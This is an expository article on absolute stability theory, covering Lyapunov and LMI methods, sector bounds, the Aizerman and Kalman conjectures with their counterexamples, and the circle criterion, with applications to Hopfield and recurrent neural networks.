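# Absolute stability theory and the early stability analysis of Hopfield and recurrent neural networks

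## Feedback loops, Lyapunov functions and bounds on a nonlinearity

Absolute stability theory is a branch of control theory, the engineering science of systems that correct themselves by feedback. It deals with a loop that connects a linear dynamic system, whose equations are known, to a nonlinear element, such as an amplifier that saturates, whose exact response curve is unknown. The aim is to find conditions under which the loop settles to rest for every curve in a stated class.

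The problem dates from the 1940s, when Lur'e, Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union studied control systems with a nonlinearity in the actuator, the part that acts on the machine. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, recount that these researchers checked their stability conditions by hand, which limited them to systems with two or three state variables. A recurrent neural network, in which neurons feed their outputs back to one another, also combines a linear part, the wiring between neurons, with a nonlinear part, the simple function each neuron applies. In the 1980s and 1990s researchers applied the theory to these networks, especially the Hopfield network, an electrical model of interconnected neurons. Some current methods for certifying neural networks still use the same inequalities.

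### States, equilibria and Lyapunov functions

The state of a system is the list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) that determines its future, such as the capacitor voltages in a circuit. A state equation x' = f(x) gives the rate of change of the state at each point. An equilibrium is a point xₑ with f(xₑ) = 0, so a system that starts there stays there. We usually shift the coordinates so that xₑ = 0.

An equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable if every trajectory converges to it. Textbooks usually also require that trajectories starting near the equilibrium stay near it. Such an equilibrium must be the only one, because a system that starts at another equilibrium stays there.

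Most nonlinear state equations x' = f(x) have no closed-form solution, but around 1890 Lyapunov found a way to prove convergence without one. His method uses a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit as x moves away. Along a trajectory, V changes at the rate V' = ∇V(x)ᵀf(x), which can be computed without solving the equation. If V' is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, V is a Lyapunov function and the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable.

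Stanford's *Basic Lyapunov theory* (2009) gives a short proof by contradiction. V decreases along the trajectory and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some level ε. Suppose ε were positive. The trajectory would then stay in the region where V lies between ε and its starting value. That region is closed and bounded and excludes the equilibrium, so V' has a largest value −a there, with a > 0. V would therefore drop by at least a per unit of time and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So ε = 0, and x converges to the equilibrium.

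A single neuron that feeds its own output back to itself with weight w makes a good first example:

x' = −x + w·tanh(x)

For the neuron x' = −x + w·tanh(x), the Lyapunov function V = x²/2 has derivative V' = −x² + w·x·tanh(x). Since tanh(x) has the same sign as x and is never larger in magnitude, 0 ≤ x·tanh(x) ≤ x². This gives V' ≤ −(1 − w)x² for 0 ≤ w < 1 and V' ≤ −x² for negative w, so the neuron settles to zero from any initial state whenever w < 1. With w = 2 it has three equilibria, at 0 and about ±1.915, so none of them is globally stable.

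The argument used only one property of tanh, the inequality 0 ≤ x·tanh(x) ≤ x², so the proof covers every function that satisfies the same inequality. Stanford's lecture has a similar example with two variables, x₁' = −x₁ + g(x₂) and x₂' = −x₂ + h(x₁), where g and h are known only to satisfy |g(u)| ≤ |u|/2 and |h(u)| ≤ |u|/2. With V = (x₁² + x₂²)/2, the cross terms x₁g(x₂) + x₂h(x₁) add up to at most |x₁x₂| ≤ (x₁² + x₂²)/2. Hence V' ≤ −V, and the state shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t/2) for every such g and h.

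A candidate V that fails settles nothing, since another might work. Much of the theory is about how to look for a good one.

### Linear matrix inequalities

For a linear system x' = Ax the natural candidate is a quadratic form V = xᵀPx with P a symmetric matrix. V is positive away from zero exactly when P is positive definite (P > 0), and V' = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. So the task is to find P satisfying

P > 0 and AᵀP + PA < 0,

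where "< 0" means negative definite. Lyapunov proved that such a P exists if and only if the linear system is stable.

The choice of P matters even in small systems. The system x₁' = −x₁ + 4x₂, x₂' = −x₂ is stable, but V = x₁² + x₂² is not a Lyapunov function for it, because V is increasing at x₁ = x₂ = 1. With V = x₁² + p·x₂² instead, the matrix AᵀP + PA has −2 and −2p on the diagonal and 4 in both off-diagonal entries, so it is negative definite exactly when p > 4.

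The condition on P is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires a symmetric matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns, possibly with a constant term, to be positive or negative definite. The solutions of an LMI form a convex set, meaning that every point on the line segment between two solutions is also a solution. In the example, the set is the half-line p > 4. Convexity makes the search practical because an algorithm cannot get stuck at a point that is best only among its neighbours. In 1988 Nesterov and Nemirovskii developed interior-point methods that apply directly to LMIs. Boyd and his co-authors based their book on the observation that a great many control problems reduce to LMIs, and they regarded a problem as solved once it was in this form.

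If a solver finds no P, this shows only that no Lyapunov function of the chosen form satisfies the given inequalities. For a linear system, this amounts to a proof of instability by Lyapunov's theorem, but a system with a nonlinearity in the loop may still be stable.

### The linear part as a frequency response

The standard form of the loop is

x' = Ax − Bφ(y), y = Cx,

where y is the signal that the linear part sends to the nonlinearity φ, and −φ(y) is what comes back. Engineers call this a Lur'e system, provided φ is memoryless, so that its output at each moment depends only on its input at that moment.

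The matrices A, B and C define the transfer function G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B, a function of a complex variable s that relates the linear part's input to its output. If the linear part is stable and receives a sine wave of frequency ω, its output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with its amplitude multiplied by |G(jω)| and its phase shifted by the angle of G(jω), where j is the square root of −1. For the single neuron above, the linear part is x' = −x plus an input, so G(s) = 1/(s + 1). This linear part weakens high frequencies and delays them by almost a quarter-cycle.

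The Nyquist plot is the curve that G(jω) traces in the complex plane as ω runs from −∞ to ∞. For a linear feedback φ(y) = ky with k positive and G stable, the loop is stable exactly when this curve neither touches nor encircles the point −1/k. Smith and Maciejowski (2011), in *Circle and Popov Criteria*, also state that if G is unstable, the curve must encircle −1/k anticlockwise once for each unstable pole, a pole being a value of s at which G becomes infinite.

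The University of Siena's lecture notes *Absolute stability* use the example G(s) = 4/((1 + s)(1 + s/2)(1 + s/3)). Its curve starts at 4 for ω = 0 and crosses the negative real axis at −0.4, where ω² = 11. The loop is therefore stable for every constant gain k from 0 up to 2.5, where it begins to oscillate. A nonlinear φ has no single gain k, and so no single point −1/k to check, so the analysis needs a bound on how much φ can vary.

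### Sector bounds and slope bounds

A function φ lies in the sector [0, k] if its graph stays between the horizontal axis and the line of slope k through the origin. In symbols, 0 ≤ yφ(y) ≤ ky² for every y. This forces φ(0) = 0 when φ is continuous. The slope bound is about pairs of points: φ has slopes in [0, k] if the chord joining any two points of its graph has a slope between 0 and k,

0 ≤ (φ(a) − φ(b))/(a − b) ≤ k for all a ≠ b.

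Two of the most common activation functions in neural networks, tanh and ReLU, satisfy both bounds with k = 1. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², which lies between 0 and 1, and the slope of any chord equals the derivative at some point between the chord's endpoints. ReLU, the function max(0, y), has slope 0 for negative y and slope 1 for positive y, so a chord across the corner has a slope between 0 and 1. Both functions are zero at y = 0, so setting b = 0 in the slope bound gives the sector bound. The graph of ReLU lies on the edges of the sector.

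The logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−y)) has slope at most 1/4, but it equals 1/2 at zero, so it lies in no sector [0, k] unless it is shifted down by 1/2.

A sector bound does not imply a slope bound. The function φ(y) = y·sin²(y) is in the sector [0, 1] because sin² lies between 0 and 1. But φ(π) = 0 and φ(3π/2) = 3π/2, so the chord between those points has slope 3. The chord from π/2 to π has slope −1. Such chords get steeper without limit as y grows, so no slope bound holds for any finite k.

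Other sectors reduce to this one. Stanford's *Analysis of systems with sector nonlinearities* (2009) defines a general sector [l, u] by two lines through the origin with slopes l and u. Subtracting ly from φ and adding the same term to the linear part replaces A by A − lBC. This leaves the loop unchanged, and the new nonlinearity lies in [0, u − l].

### The quadratic form, and what it leaves out

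The sector bound has an equivalent form that the rest of the theory uses constantly:

φ(y)(ky − φ(y)) ≥ 0.

The product is nonnegative when φ(y) and ky − φ(y) do not have opposite signs, which is to say that φ(y) lies between 0 and ky. The slope bound is the same inequality between differences. With Δy = a − b and Δφ = φ(a) − φ(b), it reads

Δφ(kΔy − Δφ) ≥ 0.

Both are quadratic constraints, meaning quadratic inequalities that the input and output of the nonlinearity always satisfy. The time derivative V' of a quadratic Lyapunov function is quadratic in the same signals, so one can add the constraint to V' with a nonnegative weight (the S-procedure) and get an LMI in which φ no longer appears and the unknowns are P and the weight.

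Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, describe the step as removing the activation functions from the network while keeping the constraints they impose on the signals. Anything proved about all signals that obey the constraints also holds for the original network, because its signals are among them. Failure to find a proof is inconclusive, because the cause may be some other function that satisfies the same constraints.

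The single neuron with w = 1 is an example. With tanh, V' = −x(x − tanh(x)), which is negative for every x ≠ 0, so the neuron still settles to zero, though slowly. With ReLU, the equation for positive x becomes x' = −x + x = 0, so every positive value is an equilibrium. Both functions satisfy the sector and slope inequalities with k = 1, so no test based on those inequalities alone can prove that the tanh neuron settles to zero.

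The sector inequality does not capture how tanh bends away from the line of slope 1. It also lets the output grow as fast as y, although tanh never exceeds 1. In a network with many neurons, the inequalities are written one neuron at a time, so they omit the fact that all the neurons apply the same function. Fazlyab and his co-authors recover some of this information by adding further quadratic constraints, some for bounded outputs and others comparing pairs of neurons, but these make the problem larger. Because the sector inequality applies to each instant separately, it also allows φ to change over time, whereas a fixed activation function stays the same.

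A stability condition can reject many stable networks if it covers a needlessly wide class of nonlinearities. Many papers on recurrent networks assume only that |g(a) − g(b)| ≤ |a − b|, which is a slope bound of [−1, 1]. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) object in *Contracting Neural Networks* that ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are also nondecreasing, and that ignoring this makes stability conditions too strict. For example, the single neuron with w = −5 is stable for every function in the sector [0, 1], but the wider class includes g(x) = −x, which gives x' = 4x and makes any nonzero state grow without bound.

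### The Hopfield network as a Lur'e system

Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, described a circuit of amplifiers joined by resistors. Each neuron has an input voltage that charges a capacitor, leaks away through a resistance, and receives current from the outputs of the other neurons. The output is an increasing, S-shaped function of the input voltage. If all neurons share the same time constant (resistance times capacitance) and time is measured in that unit, his equation becomes

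x' = −x + Wg(x) + u.

Here x holds the input voltages, g applies each neuron's activation function to its own entry of x, W holds the connection weights and u the constant external inputs. For u = 0 and g(0) = 0, one line puts it in the standard form x' = Ax − Bφ(y), y = Cx:

A = −I, B = −W, C = I, φ = g.

The loop now has n nonlinearities, one per neuron, each with its own sector inequality. Any sum of these inequalities with nonnegative weights is also a valid quadratic constraint, so an LMI test has n free weights instead of one.

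A nonzero u moves the equilibrium away from the origin, and this is where the slope bound becomes necessary. Let x* be an equilibrium and measure the state from there, z = x − x*. Subtracting the equilibrium equation removes u:

z' = −z + W(g(z + x*) − g(x*)).

The bracket is a new nonlinearity that vanishes at z = 0. If g has slopes in [0, k], the bracket lies in the sector [0, k] for every x*. A sector bound on g alone would not guarantee this. For example, y·sin²(y) lies in the sector [0, 1], but when it is recentred at π, its graph leaves that sector for small negative z.

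The calculation assumes that an equilibrium exists. Zhang, Wang and Liu (2014), in *A Comprehensive Review of Stability Analysis of Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that bounded activation functions such as tanh guarantee one by a fixed-point theorem, whereas unbounded ones, which include ReLU, need a separate proof. They also explain that researchers wanted the equilibrium to be unique because engineers used these circuits to solve optimisation problems, with the resting state as the answer, and a circuit with several equilibria could settle at a bad one. Hopfield's own paper was about memory. A network that stores several patterns needs a stable equilibrium for each, so it cannot be globally asymptotically stable, and Hopfield instead used an energy function to prove convergence.

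## The Lur'e problem and the failure of tests on linear gains

In 1944, forty years before Hopfield's circuit, Lur'e and Postnikov posed a stability problem for the loop x' = Ax − Bφ(y), y = Cx, where φ is a single nonlinearity in the sector [0, k]. The problem is to find conditions on A, B, C and k under which x = 0 is globally asymptotically stable for every such φ. A loop with this property is called absolutely stable in the sector [0, k].

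The practical reason was that the parts of a control system change in service. Liberzon, in *Absolute Stability of Dynamical Systems (Survey)*, describes these changes as unknown at the outset but inevitable. An engineer may not know what curve an actuator will follow after years of wear, but still be confident that the curve will stay inside a certain angle. Liberzon credits Bulgakov as the first to describe a nonlinearity only by such an angle, in 1942. Bulgakov wanted conditions that rule out self-sustained oscillations, and Lur'e and Postnikov adopted his description.

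The problem is hard because the loop must settle for every φ in the sector. A simulation or proof for one particular φ establishes nothing about the others, whereas a single φ that keeps the loop from settling refutes absolute stability. A proof therefore has to work from the sector inequality alone. It may use a different Lyapunov function for each φ, such as one containing an integral of φ, provided that the same argument works for all of them. Kalman, in *Lyapunov Functions for the Problem of Lur'e in Automatic Control* (1963), uses "problem of Lur'e" for the narrower question of when a Lyapunov function made of a quadratic form plus such an integral exists.

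### Aizerman's conjecture

The sector [0, k] contains the linear functions φ(y) = hy with 0 ≤ h ≤ k, so an absolutely stable loop must be stable for each of these constant gains. In 1949 Aizerman conjectured the converse, that a loop stable for every constant gain from 0 to k is stable for every φ in the sector. Had he been right, the Lur'e problem would have reduced to checking linear systems, which is routine.

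The conjecture grew out of a case where linear analysis had worked. *Coexistence of hidden attractors and multistability in counterexamples to the Kalman conjecture* (Kuznetsov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2019) traces it to research on the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. In 1877 Vyshnegradsky derived stability conditions for the governor from a linear model without dry friction. Critics doubted them because Léauté had shown in 1885 that dry friction can produce sustained oscillations. In 1944 Andronov and Maier proved that the conditions guarantee stability even with dry friction, and a discussion of their work at Andronov's seminar in Moscow prompted Aizerman's question.

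There is also a direct argument for the conjecture. For y ≠ 0, let h(y) = φ(y)/y, which lies between 0 and k. At each moment the nonlinear loop moves as a linear loop with gain h(y) would, and by assumption all of those linear loops are stable. This argument is a proof when the loop has one state variable, because the equation becomes x' = (a − bc·h)x and the bracket is negative for every allowed h, so |x| shrinks at every moment.

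With two or more state variables the argument breaks down, because a stable linear loop can grow for a while before it decays, and a change of gain can cut off the decay. Take the oscillator

y'' + 0.1y' + (1 + h)y = 0,

which is stable for every constant h ≥ 0. Now set h = 0 while y moves away from zero and h = 3 while it moves back. The oscillator swings out against a weak spring and returns under a spring four times as stiff, so it passes through zero about 1.8 times as fast as it did the time before. The swings grow without limit, although each of the two gains on its own makes them die out.

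This example needs a gain that depends on the direction of motion. A memoryless φ cannot provide one, because φ(y)/y has the same value at a given y on the way out and on the way back. If φ may also change with time, its gain can follow any such schedule. Liberzon reports that Pyatnitsky proved in 1970 that a loop is absolutely stable for all time-varying functions in the sector exactly when it is stable for all time-varying gains between 0 and k, of which constant gains are only a small part.

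Harmonic balance, an approximation that engineers used to predict oscillations, also wrongly supports the conjecture. The method assumes that y is close to a sine wave and replaces φ by an equivalent constant gain, a weighted average of φ(y)/y over one cycle. If every value of φ(y)/y lies in the sector, so does the average. A sustained oscillation would need an equivalent gain that puts the linear loop on the edge of instability. Aizerman's condition excludes such gains from the sector, so harmonic balance predicts no oscillation. Kuznetsov and Leonov, in *Hidden oscillations*, give this derivation as an example of the method leading to a false result. The method neglects the higher harmonics in a real oscillation, which can sustain it.

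For two state variables, the conjecture holds except in a special case where trajectories run off to infinity. *Counterexamples to the Kalman Conjectures* (Kuznetsov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2018) credits this result to 1952 work by Malkin, Erugin and Krasovsky. The conjecture fails for three state variables. In 1956 Pliss constructed a third-order loop that is stable for every constant gain in the sector but not for every φ. *On problems of Aizerman and Kalman* (Leonov, Kuznetsov and Bragin, 2010) reports that Pliss had an analytical method for finding periodic oscillations in third-order systems that pass the linear test, and that this method later turned out to be a special version of harmonic balance for a critical case.

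### Kalman's conjecture

Kalman, unaware of Aizerman's work, proposed a more cautious version in 1957. He replaced the bound on φ(y)/y with a bound on the slope φ'(y). He wrote that if the loop is stable for every constant gain equal to some slope of φ, "it is intuitively clear that the system must be monostable", meaning that every trajectory converges to one stable equilibrium.

Since the slope bound is the stricter of the two, Kalman's conjecture covers fewer functions than Aizerman's. It excludes curves that jump or turn back on themselves. It also has an intuitive justification of its own. The small difference z between two neighbouring trajectories satisfies

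z' = (A − φ'(y(t))BC)z,

and at each moment this is a linear loop with an allowed gain. If all of those loops are stable, one might expect neighbouring trajectories to draw together. But φ'(y(t)) changes as y moves, so the argument has the same gap as Aizerman's.

Restricting the slope helps in small systems. Barabanov proved that Kalman's conjecture holds for up to three state variables, whereas Pliss's example shows that the corresponding claim for sector bounds fails at order three. Heath, Carrasco and Zhang (2021), in *Phase limitations of multipliers at harmonics*, note that Barabanov's proof uses a subclass of the multipliers available for slope-restricted functions.

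Kalman's conjecture is false at order four, but this took decades to establish. Fitts (1966), in *Two counterexamples to Aizerman's conjecture*, reported simulated feedback loops that kept oscillating when they should have come to rest according to the conjecture. One was a fourth-order loop with a cubic nonlinearity, φ(y) = y³, whose slope is never negative, so it counted against Kalman's conjecture as well as Aizerman's. The other was a third-order loop. Singh (1975), in *A note on "Two counterexamples to Aizerman's conjecture"*, showed that this third-order example is wrong for some parameter values, and Grabowski (1980), in a note of the same title, found another case where it fails.

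Barabanov then argued that some of the fourth-order examples were wrong too. He offered a construction with a φ close to the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, but other mathematicians found gaps in it. In 1996 Bernat and Llibre proposed starting instead from the saturation function, which has slope 1 until it reaches ±1 and is constant beyond that. In 2010 Leonov, Kuznetsov and Bragin found that some of Fitts's examples were right after all and added a counterexample with a smooth function. Such examples are hard to check partly because a lightly damped loop can oscillate for a long time before it comes to rest, so a simulation of limited length and accuracy may not distinguish a slow decay from a permanent oscillation.

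### A stable equilibrium beside an oscillation

The smooth counterexample uses tanh. Kuznetsov and Leonov give its equations:

x₁' = −x₂ − 10φ(σ)

x₂' = x₁ − 10.1φ(σ)

x₃' = x₄

x₄' = −x₃ − x₄ + φ(σ)

σ = x₁ − 10.1x₃ − 0.1x₄, φ(σ) = tanh(σ)

Here σ corresponds to y. At an equilibrium all four derivatives are zero, which gives x₁ = 10.1φ, x₃ = φ and x₄ = 0. Then σ = 10.1φ − 10.1φ = 0, so the origin is the only equilibrium.

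To apply the linear test, replace φ(σ) by kσ. The eigenvalues of the resulting linear loop are the roots of

s⁴ + (1 + 10.1k)s³ + (2 + 10k)s² + s + 1.

The Routh test uses a polynomial's coefficients to determine whether all its roots have negative real parts, without computing the roots. For a polynomial s⁴ + a₃s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ with positive coefficients, the condition is a₃a₂a₁ > a₁² + a₃²a₀. Here it reduces to 10k > 1.01k², so the loop is stable for every constant gain k between 0 and about 9.9. The slopes of tanh are greater than 0 and at most 1, which is within that range. Kalman's condition therefore holds, and every trajectory should converge to the origin.

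Trajectories that start close enough to the origin converge to it, because tanh(σ) is close to σ there and the loop with k = 1 is stable. Further out, Kuznetsov and Leonov found a sustained periodic oscillation. They began with an artificial φ that follows the line of slope 1 up to a small threshold and then drops to a much smaller constant value. For this function, a theorem guarantees a periodic solution near the point x₂ = −1.7513, with the other variables at zero. The oscillation persisted as they changed φ in small steps, first into the saturation function and then into tanh, starting each simulation from the point where the previous one had ended.

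Such a search is necessary because the standard method, which starts a simulation near an unstable equilibrium and follows the trajectory, fails here. The loop's only equilibrium is stable, and simulations that start near it return to it. Leonov and Kuznetsov introduced the term hidden oscillation in 2009 for an oscillation whose basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which trajectories approach it, does not reach into the neighbourhood of any equilibrium. Engineers can miss the oscillation in this loop, which passes the linear test and every test with small disturbances but oscillates indefinitely after a large one.

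A loop can have several such oscillations. In a 2019 paper, Kuznetsov, Kuznetsova and colleagues combined Fitts's linear part with φ(σ) = tanh(100σ), a smooth function that is close to a switch. With their parameters, the linear loop is stable for every constant gain above about −0.043. They nevertheless found three stable oscillations in addition to the stable equilibrium, and confirmed that trajectories starting from a grid of points around each oscillation converge to it.

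These results are numerical, but there are also mathematical proofs of the same behaviour. *On counterexamples to Aizerman and Kalman conjectures* (2022) proves that a limit cycle (an isolated periodic oscillation) exists in such systems while states near the equilibrium converge to it.

### Counterexamples in discrete time

A discrete-time loop updates its state in steps, x(i+1) = Ax(i) − Bφ(Cx(i)), as digital controllers and most recurrent networks in software do. Kalman's conjecture is weaker still in this setting, since it holds for one state variable and fails for two. Heath, Carrasco and de la Sen (2015), in *Second-order counterexamples to the discrete-time Kalman conjecture*, give examples that a reader can check by hand. One of them is

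x₁(i+1) = 0.5x₁(i) + 1.6x₂(i)

x₂(i+1) = N(−1.2x₁(i) − 2x₂(i)),

where N leaves its input unchanged between −2 and 1 and cuts it off outside that range. Its slopes are 0 and 1. If a constant gain k takes the place of N, the loop is stable for every k from 0 up to 25/23, or about 1.087, so the conjecture predicts that the state converges to zero.

If the state starts instead at x = (−2.398, 1), it repeats every three steps. The first step gives (0.401, 0.877), and N cuts nothing off. The second gives (1.604, −2), where N has raised −2.236 to −2. In the third, N lowers 2.075 to 1, and the state returns to its starting point. The exact values are fractions (the first coordinate of the starting point is −880/367), so the cycle is not caused by rounding. It is also stable, because a small deviation shrinks by a factor of 167/200 each cycle.

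This example depends on the asymmetry of N. If N cuts off at −1 and 1, the same loop is globally stable, and the cycle of period three disappears when the lower limit is closer to zero than about −1.585. Using only symmetric saturation may not avoid the problem, however. Heath, Carrasco and de la Sen point out that a constant disturbance or set point moves the equilibrium, and that a symmetric saturation function is generally asymmetric about the new one. The constant input u of a Hopfield network has the same effect on tanh.

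Nor does symmetry help in general. The same paper includes the loop

y(i+1) = 1.8y(i) − 0.81y(i−1) − S·sat(y(i)),

where sat cuts off at ±1 and S is the slope of the nonlinearity S·sat. For constant gains the loop is stable up to 3.61. With S = 2.1 it has a cycle of period four, which runs through 1.276, 1.032, −1.276 and −1.032, and such a cycle exists for every S above about 2.035. A designer who relied on the linear limit would overestimate the safe slope by more than three quarters.

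The conjecture can also fail when the loop contains a delay. Heath, Carrasco and Zhang simulated a third-order continuous-time loop with a delay of one time unit. The linear loop is stable for gains up to 2.0931, but with a saturation function of slope 2 and a step input, the response appears to be periodic. Without the delay, Barabanov's theorem would rule out such an oscillation.

### The running example

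A simple third-order loop will serve to compare the stability criteria of the theory. It has the transfer function

G(s) = 1/(s + 1)³,

which describes three identical stages in series, each of which follows its input with a lag:

x₁' = −x₁ − φ(x₃), x₂' = −x₂ + x₁, x₃' = −x₃ + x₂, y = x₃.

With φ(y) = ky, the eigenvalues are the roots of (s + 1)³ + k = s³ + 3s² + 3s + 1 + k. For a cubic s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀, the Routh test requires positive coefficients and a₂a₁ > a₀. Here the second condition is 9 > 1 + k, so the loop is stable for every constant gain 0 ≤ k < 8. At k = 8 the polynomial factors into (s + 3)(s² + 3), and the loop oscillates steadily at frequency √3. The Nyquist plot gives the same limit, because G(j√3) = −1/8.

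The loop cannot be absolutely stable in a sector [0, k] with k ≥ 8, because that sector contains the function φ(y) = 8y, for which the loop never comes to rest. For smaller k, the Routh test covers only the linear functions in the sector. Concluding from it that the loop settles for every other φ would require Aizerman's conjecture, which Pliss disproved with a counterexample that has the same number of state variables as this loop.

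At this order, Barabanov's theorem guarantees that the loop settles if the slopes of φ stay between 0 and the linear limit. The theorem applies to φ(y) = 5·tanh(y), whose slopes lie between 0 and 5, but not to φ(y) = 5y·sin²(y), which lies in the sector [0, 5] and has unbounded slopes. The second function needs a criterion based on the sector inequality itself. The circle criterion guarantees stability for sectors up to 4, and the Popov criterion for all sectors below 8.

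## The circle criterion

The circle criterion tests for absolute stability using only the sector inequality φ(y)(ky − φ(y)) ≥ 0, so it also covers functions with unbounded slopes, such as 3y·sin²(y). The proof relies on finding one quadratic Lyapunov function that works for every function in the sector.

### From the sector inequality to an LMI

Take V = xᵀPx with P positive definite. Along the loop x' = Ax − Bφ(y), y = Cx, its derivative is

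V' = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x − 2xᵀPBφ(y).

The last term can have either sign, so V' need not be negative even if AᵀP + PA is negative definite. To bring in what we know about φ, multiply the sector inequality by 2λ, where λ is a nonnegative weight, and add it to the right-hand side. The added term is never negative, so

V' ≤ xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x − 2xᵀPBφ + 2λφ(kCx − φ).

The right-hand side is a quadratic form in x and φ together. It is negative for every nonzero pair (x, φ) exactly when

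```
[ AᵀP + PA       −PB + λkCᵀ ]
[ −BᵀP + λkC     −2λ        ]  <  0.
```

This is an LMI in P and λ. A solution with P > 0 proves that the loop is absolutely stable in the sector [0, k]. The weight λ only sets the scale, because dividing P and λ by λ gives another solution with λ = 1, the value used in the University of Siena notes.

For the single neuron x' = −x + wg(x) with g in the sector [0, 1], the matrices are A = −1, B = −w and C = 1, and P is a single number p. With λ = 1, the LMI reduces to 4p > (pw + 1)². Some positive p satisfies this exactly when w < 1, the same limit the direct argument gave for tanh.

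The third-order running example, G(s) = 1/(s + 1)³, also has a solution that is easy to check. For the sector [0, 3], take

V = x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃².

Write φ(x₃) as h·x₃, where h lies between 0 and 3 and may depend on x₃. At a given state, V' is a linear function of h, so it is negative for every allowed h if it is negative at both ends. At the ends it equals

h = 0: V' = −2(x₁ − x₂)² − 2(x₂ − 1.5x₃)² − 1.5x₃²

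h = 3: V' = −2(x₁ − x₂ + 1.5x₃)² − 2x₂² − 1.5x₃²

Both are negative for every nonzero state, so the loop settles for every φ in the sector.

### The S-procedure

Adding the weighted sector inequality is an application of the S-procedure, a method for proving that zᵀM₀z < 0 for every nonzero z with zᵀM₁z ≥ 0. It is enough to find a number τ ≥ 0 for which M₀ + τM₁ is negative definite, because then zᵀM₀z < −τzᵀM₁z ≤ 0 for every such z. In the circle criterion, z contains x and φ, M₀ represents V', and M₁ represents the sector inequality.

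Boyd and colleagues state that, with a single quadratic constraint, such a τ exists whenever the implication holds, provided that some z₀ satisfies z₀ᵀM₁z₀ > 0. This is because the pair (zᵀM₀z, zᵀM₁z) fills a convex cone in the plane as z runs over all real vectors. If the implication holds, a straight line separates this cone from the quadrant that the implication rules out, and the slope of the line gives τ. The condition on z₀ excludes a line that would make τ infinite. With several constraints, the set of joint values need not be convex, and the S-procedure can then fail to prove a true implication. This matters for a Hopfield network, which has one sector inequality per neuron.

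The sector inequality meets the condition, since y = 1 and φ = k/2 give φ(ky − φ) = k²/4 > 0. So if the LMI has no solution, no quadratic V decreases for every φ in the sector. By the linearity in h used above, the LMI is solvable exactly when the two linear loops at the ends of the sector, x' = Ax and x' = (A − kBC)x, share a quadratic Lyapunov function, which they may not do even if both are stable.

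### The frequency condition and the circle

For a stable A, the LMI has a solution exactly when

Re G(jω) > −1/k for every ω,

an equivalence that follows from the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma. The Nyquist plot must therefore lie to the right of the vertical line through −1/k.

In the running example, Re G(jω) = (1 − 3ω²)/(1 + ω²)³. Its minimum is −1/4, at ω = 1, so the criterion guarantees stability for every sector [0, k] with k < 4, which is half the linear limit of 8.

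For a general sector [l, u], moving the term ly from φ into the linear part turns the condition into

Re[(1 + uG(jω))/(1 + lG(jω))] > 0,

and the shifted linear part must be stable. If l and u are positive, the sign of this real part depends on the angle between two arrows that end at G(jω), one starting at −1/u and the other at −1/l. The real part is positive when the angle is less than 90°. By Thales' theorem, the points where it is exactly 90° form the circle whose diameter runs from −1/l to −1/u, and outside the circle the angle is smaller. The criterion takes three forms:

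- If 0 < l < u, the plot must stay outside this disc and encircle it anticlockwise once for each unstable pole of G.
- If l = 0, the left end of the diameter moves off to infinity and the disc becomes the half-plane to the left of −1/u. G must be stable, because the sector contains φ = 0.
- If l < 0 < u, G must again be stable, and the plot must stay inside the disc with diameter from −1/u to −1/l.

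When l is positive, the circle criterion requires the Nyquist plot to avoid the whole disc, while the linear Nyquist test for constant gains h between l and u requires it to avoid only the points −1/h, which form the disc's diameter.

The Siena notes apply all three forms to the stable example G(s) = 4/((1 + s)(1 + s/2)(1 + s/3)), whose linear limit is 2.5. The half-plane test gives a sector of about [0, 1.16], a disc centred at the origin gives [−0.25, 0.25], and a disc centred at 1.5 gives [−0.23, 0.71]. None of these sectors contains the other two, so the best choice depends on what the engineer knows about φ.

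The loss can be severe when G is unstable. If the factor (1 + s) becomes (s − 1), constant gains between 0.25 and about 0.42 stabilise the loop, but the notes' sector is only [0.27, 0.30]. A saturating actuator causes another problem. The ratio φ(y)/y tends to zero as y grows, so no sector with l > 0 contains the saturation function for all y. For G(s) = (s + 2)/((s + 1)(s − 1)) with a unit saturation, the notes use the sector [0.54, 1], which is valid only for |y| ≤ 1.85. The conclusion is therefore local and covers only trajectories that stay within that range, as they do if they start in a small enough level set of V.

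### Passivity, small gain and the work of the 1960s

Researchers reached the criterion by two routes. In 1964 Narendra and Goldwyn derived a geometrical criterion from a Lyapunov function, working with the internal state x. Sandberg and Zames instead treated the parts of the loop as operators that turn input signals into output signals, an approach that also covers systems with delays or infinitely many state variables. In *A Frequency-Domain Condition for the Stability of Feedback Systems* (1964), Sandberg pointed out that Nyquist's test is practical because engineers can plot the curve from measurements when a system is too complicated to model accurately. The circle criterion keeps this advantage for nonlinear loops.

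Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, proved three general theorems. One, the small-gain theorem, shows that signals stay bounded if the product of the gains around the loop is less than one. Another requires both elements to be positive, meaning that the integral of input times output is nonnegative, and one of them to be strongly positive with finite gain. The remaining theorem concerns conic relations, which generalise the sector to operators. In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems. II* (1966), he applied the theory to a loop with one nonlinear element and gave conditions involving circles in the frequency plane.

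The circle criterion follows from small gain once the sector is centred. Write φ(y) = (k/2)y + r(y), so that |r(y)| ≤ (k/2)|y|, and move the term (k/2)y into the linear part, which becomes G/(1 + kG/2). If this new linear part is stable, the small-gain condition is

(k/2)·|G(jω)| < |1 + kG(jω)/2|,

and squaring both sides reduces it to Re G(jω) > −1/k. The centring makes a large difference in the running example. The largest value of |G(jω)| is 1, at ω = 0, so small gain without centring allows only k < 1. With centring it allows k < 4.

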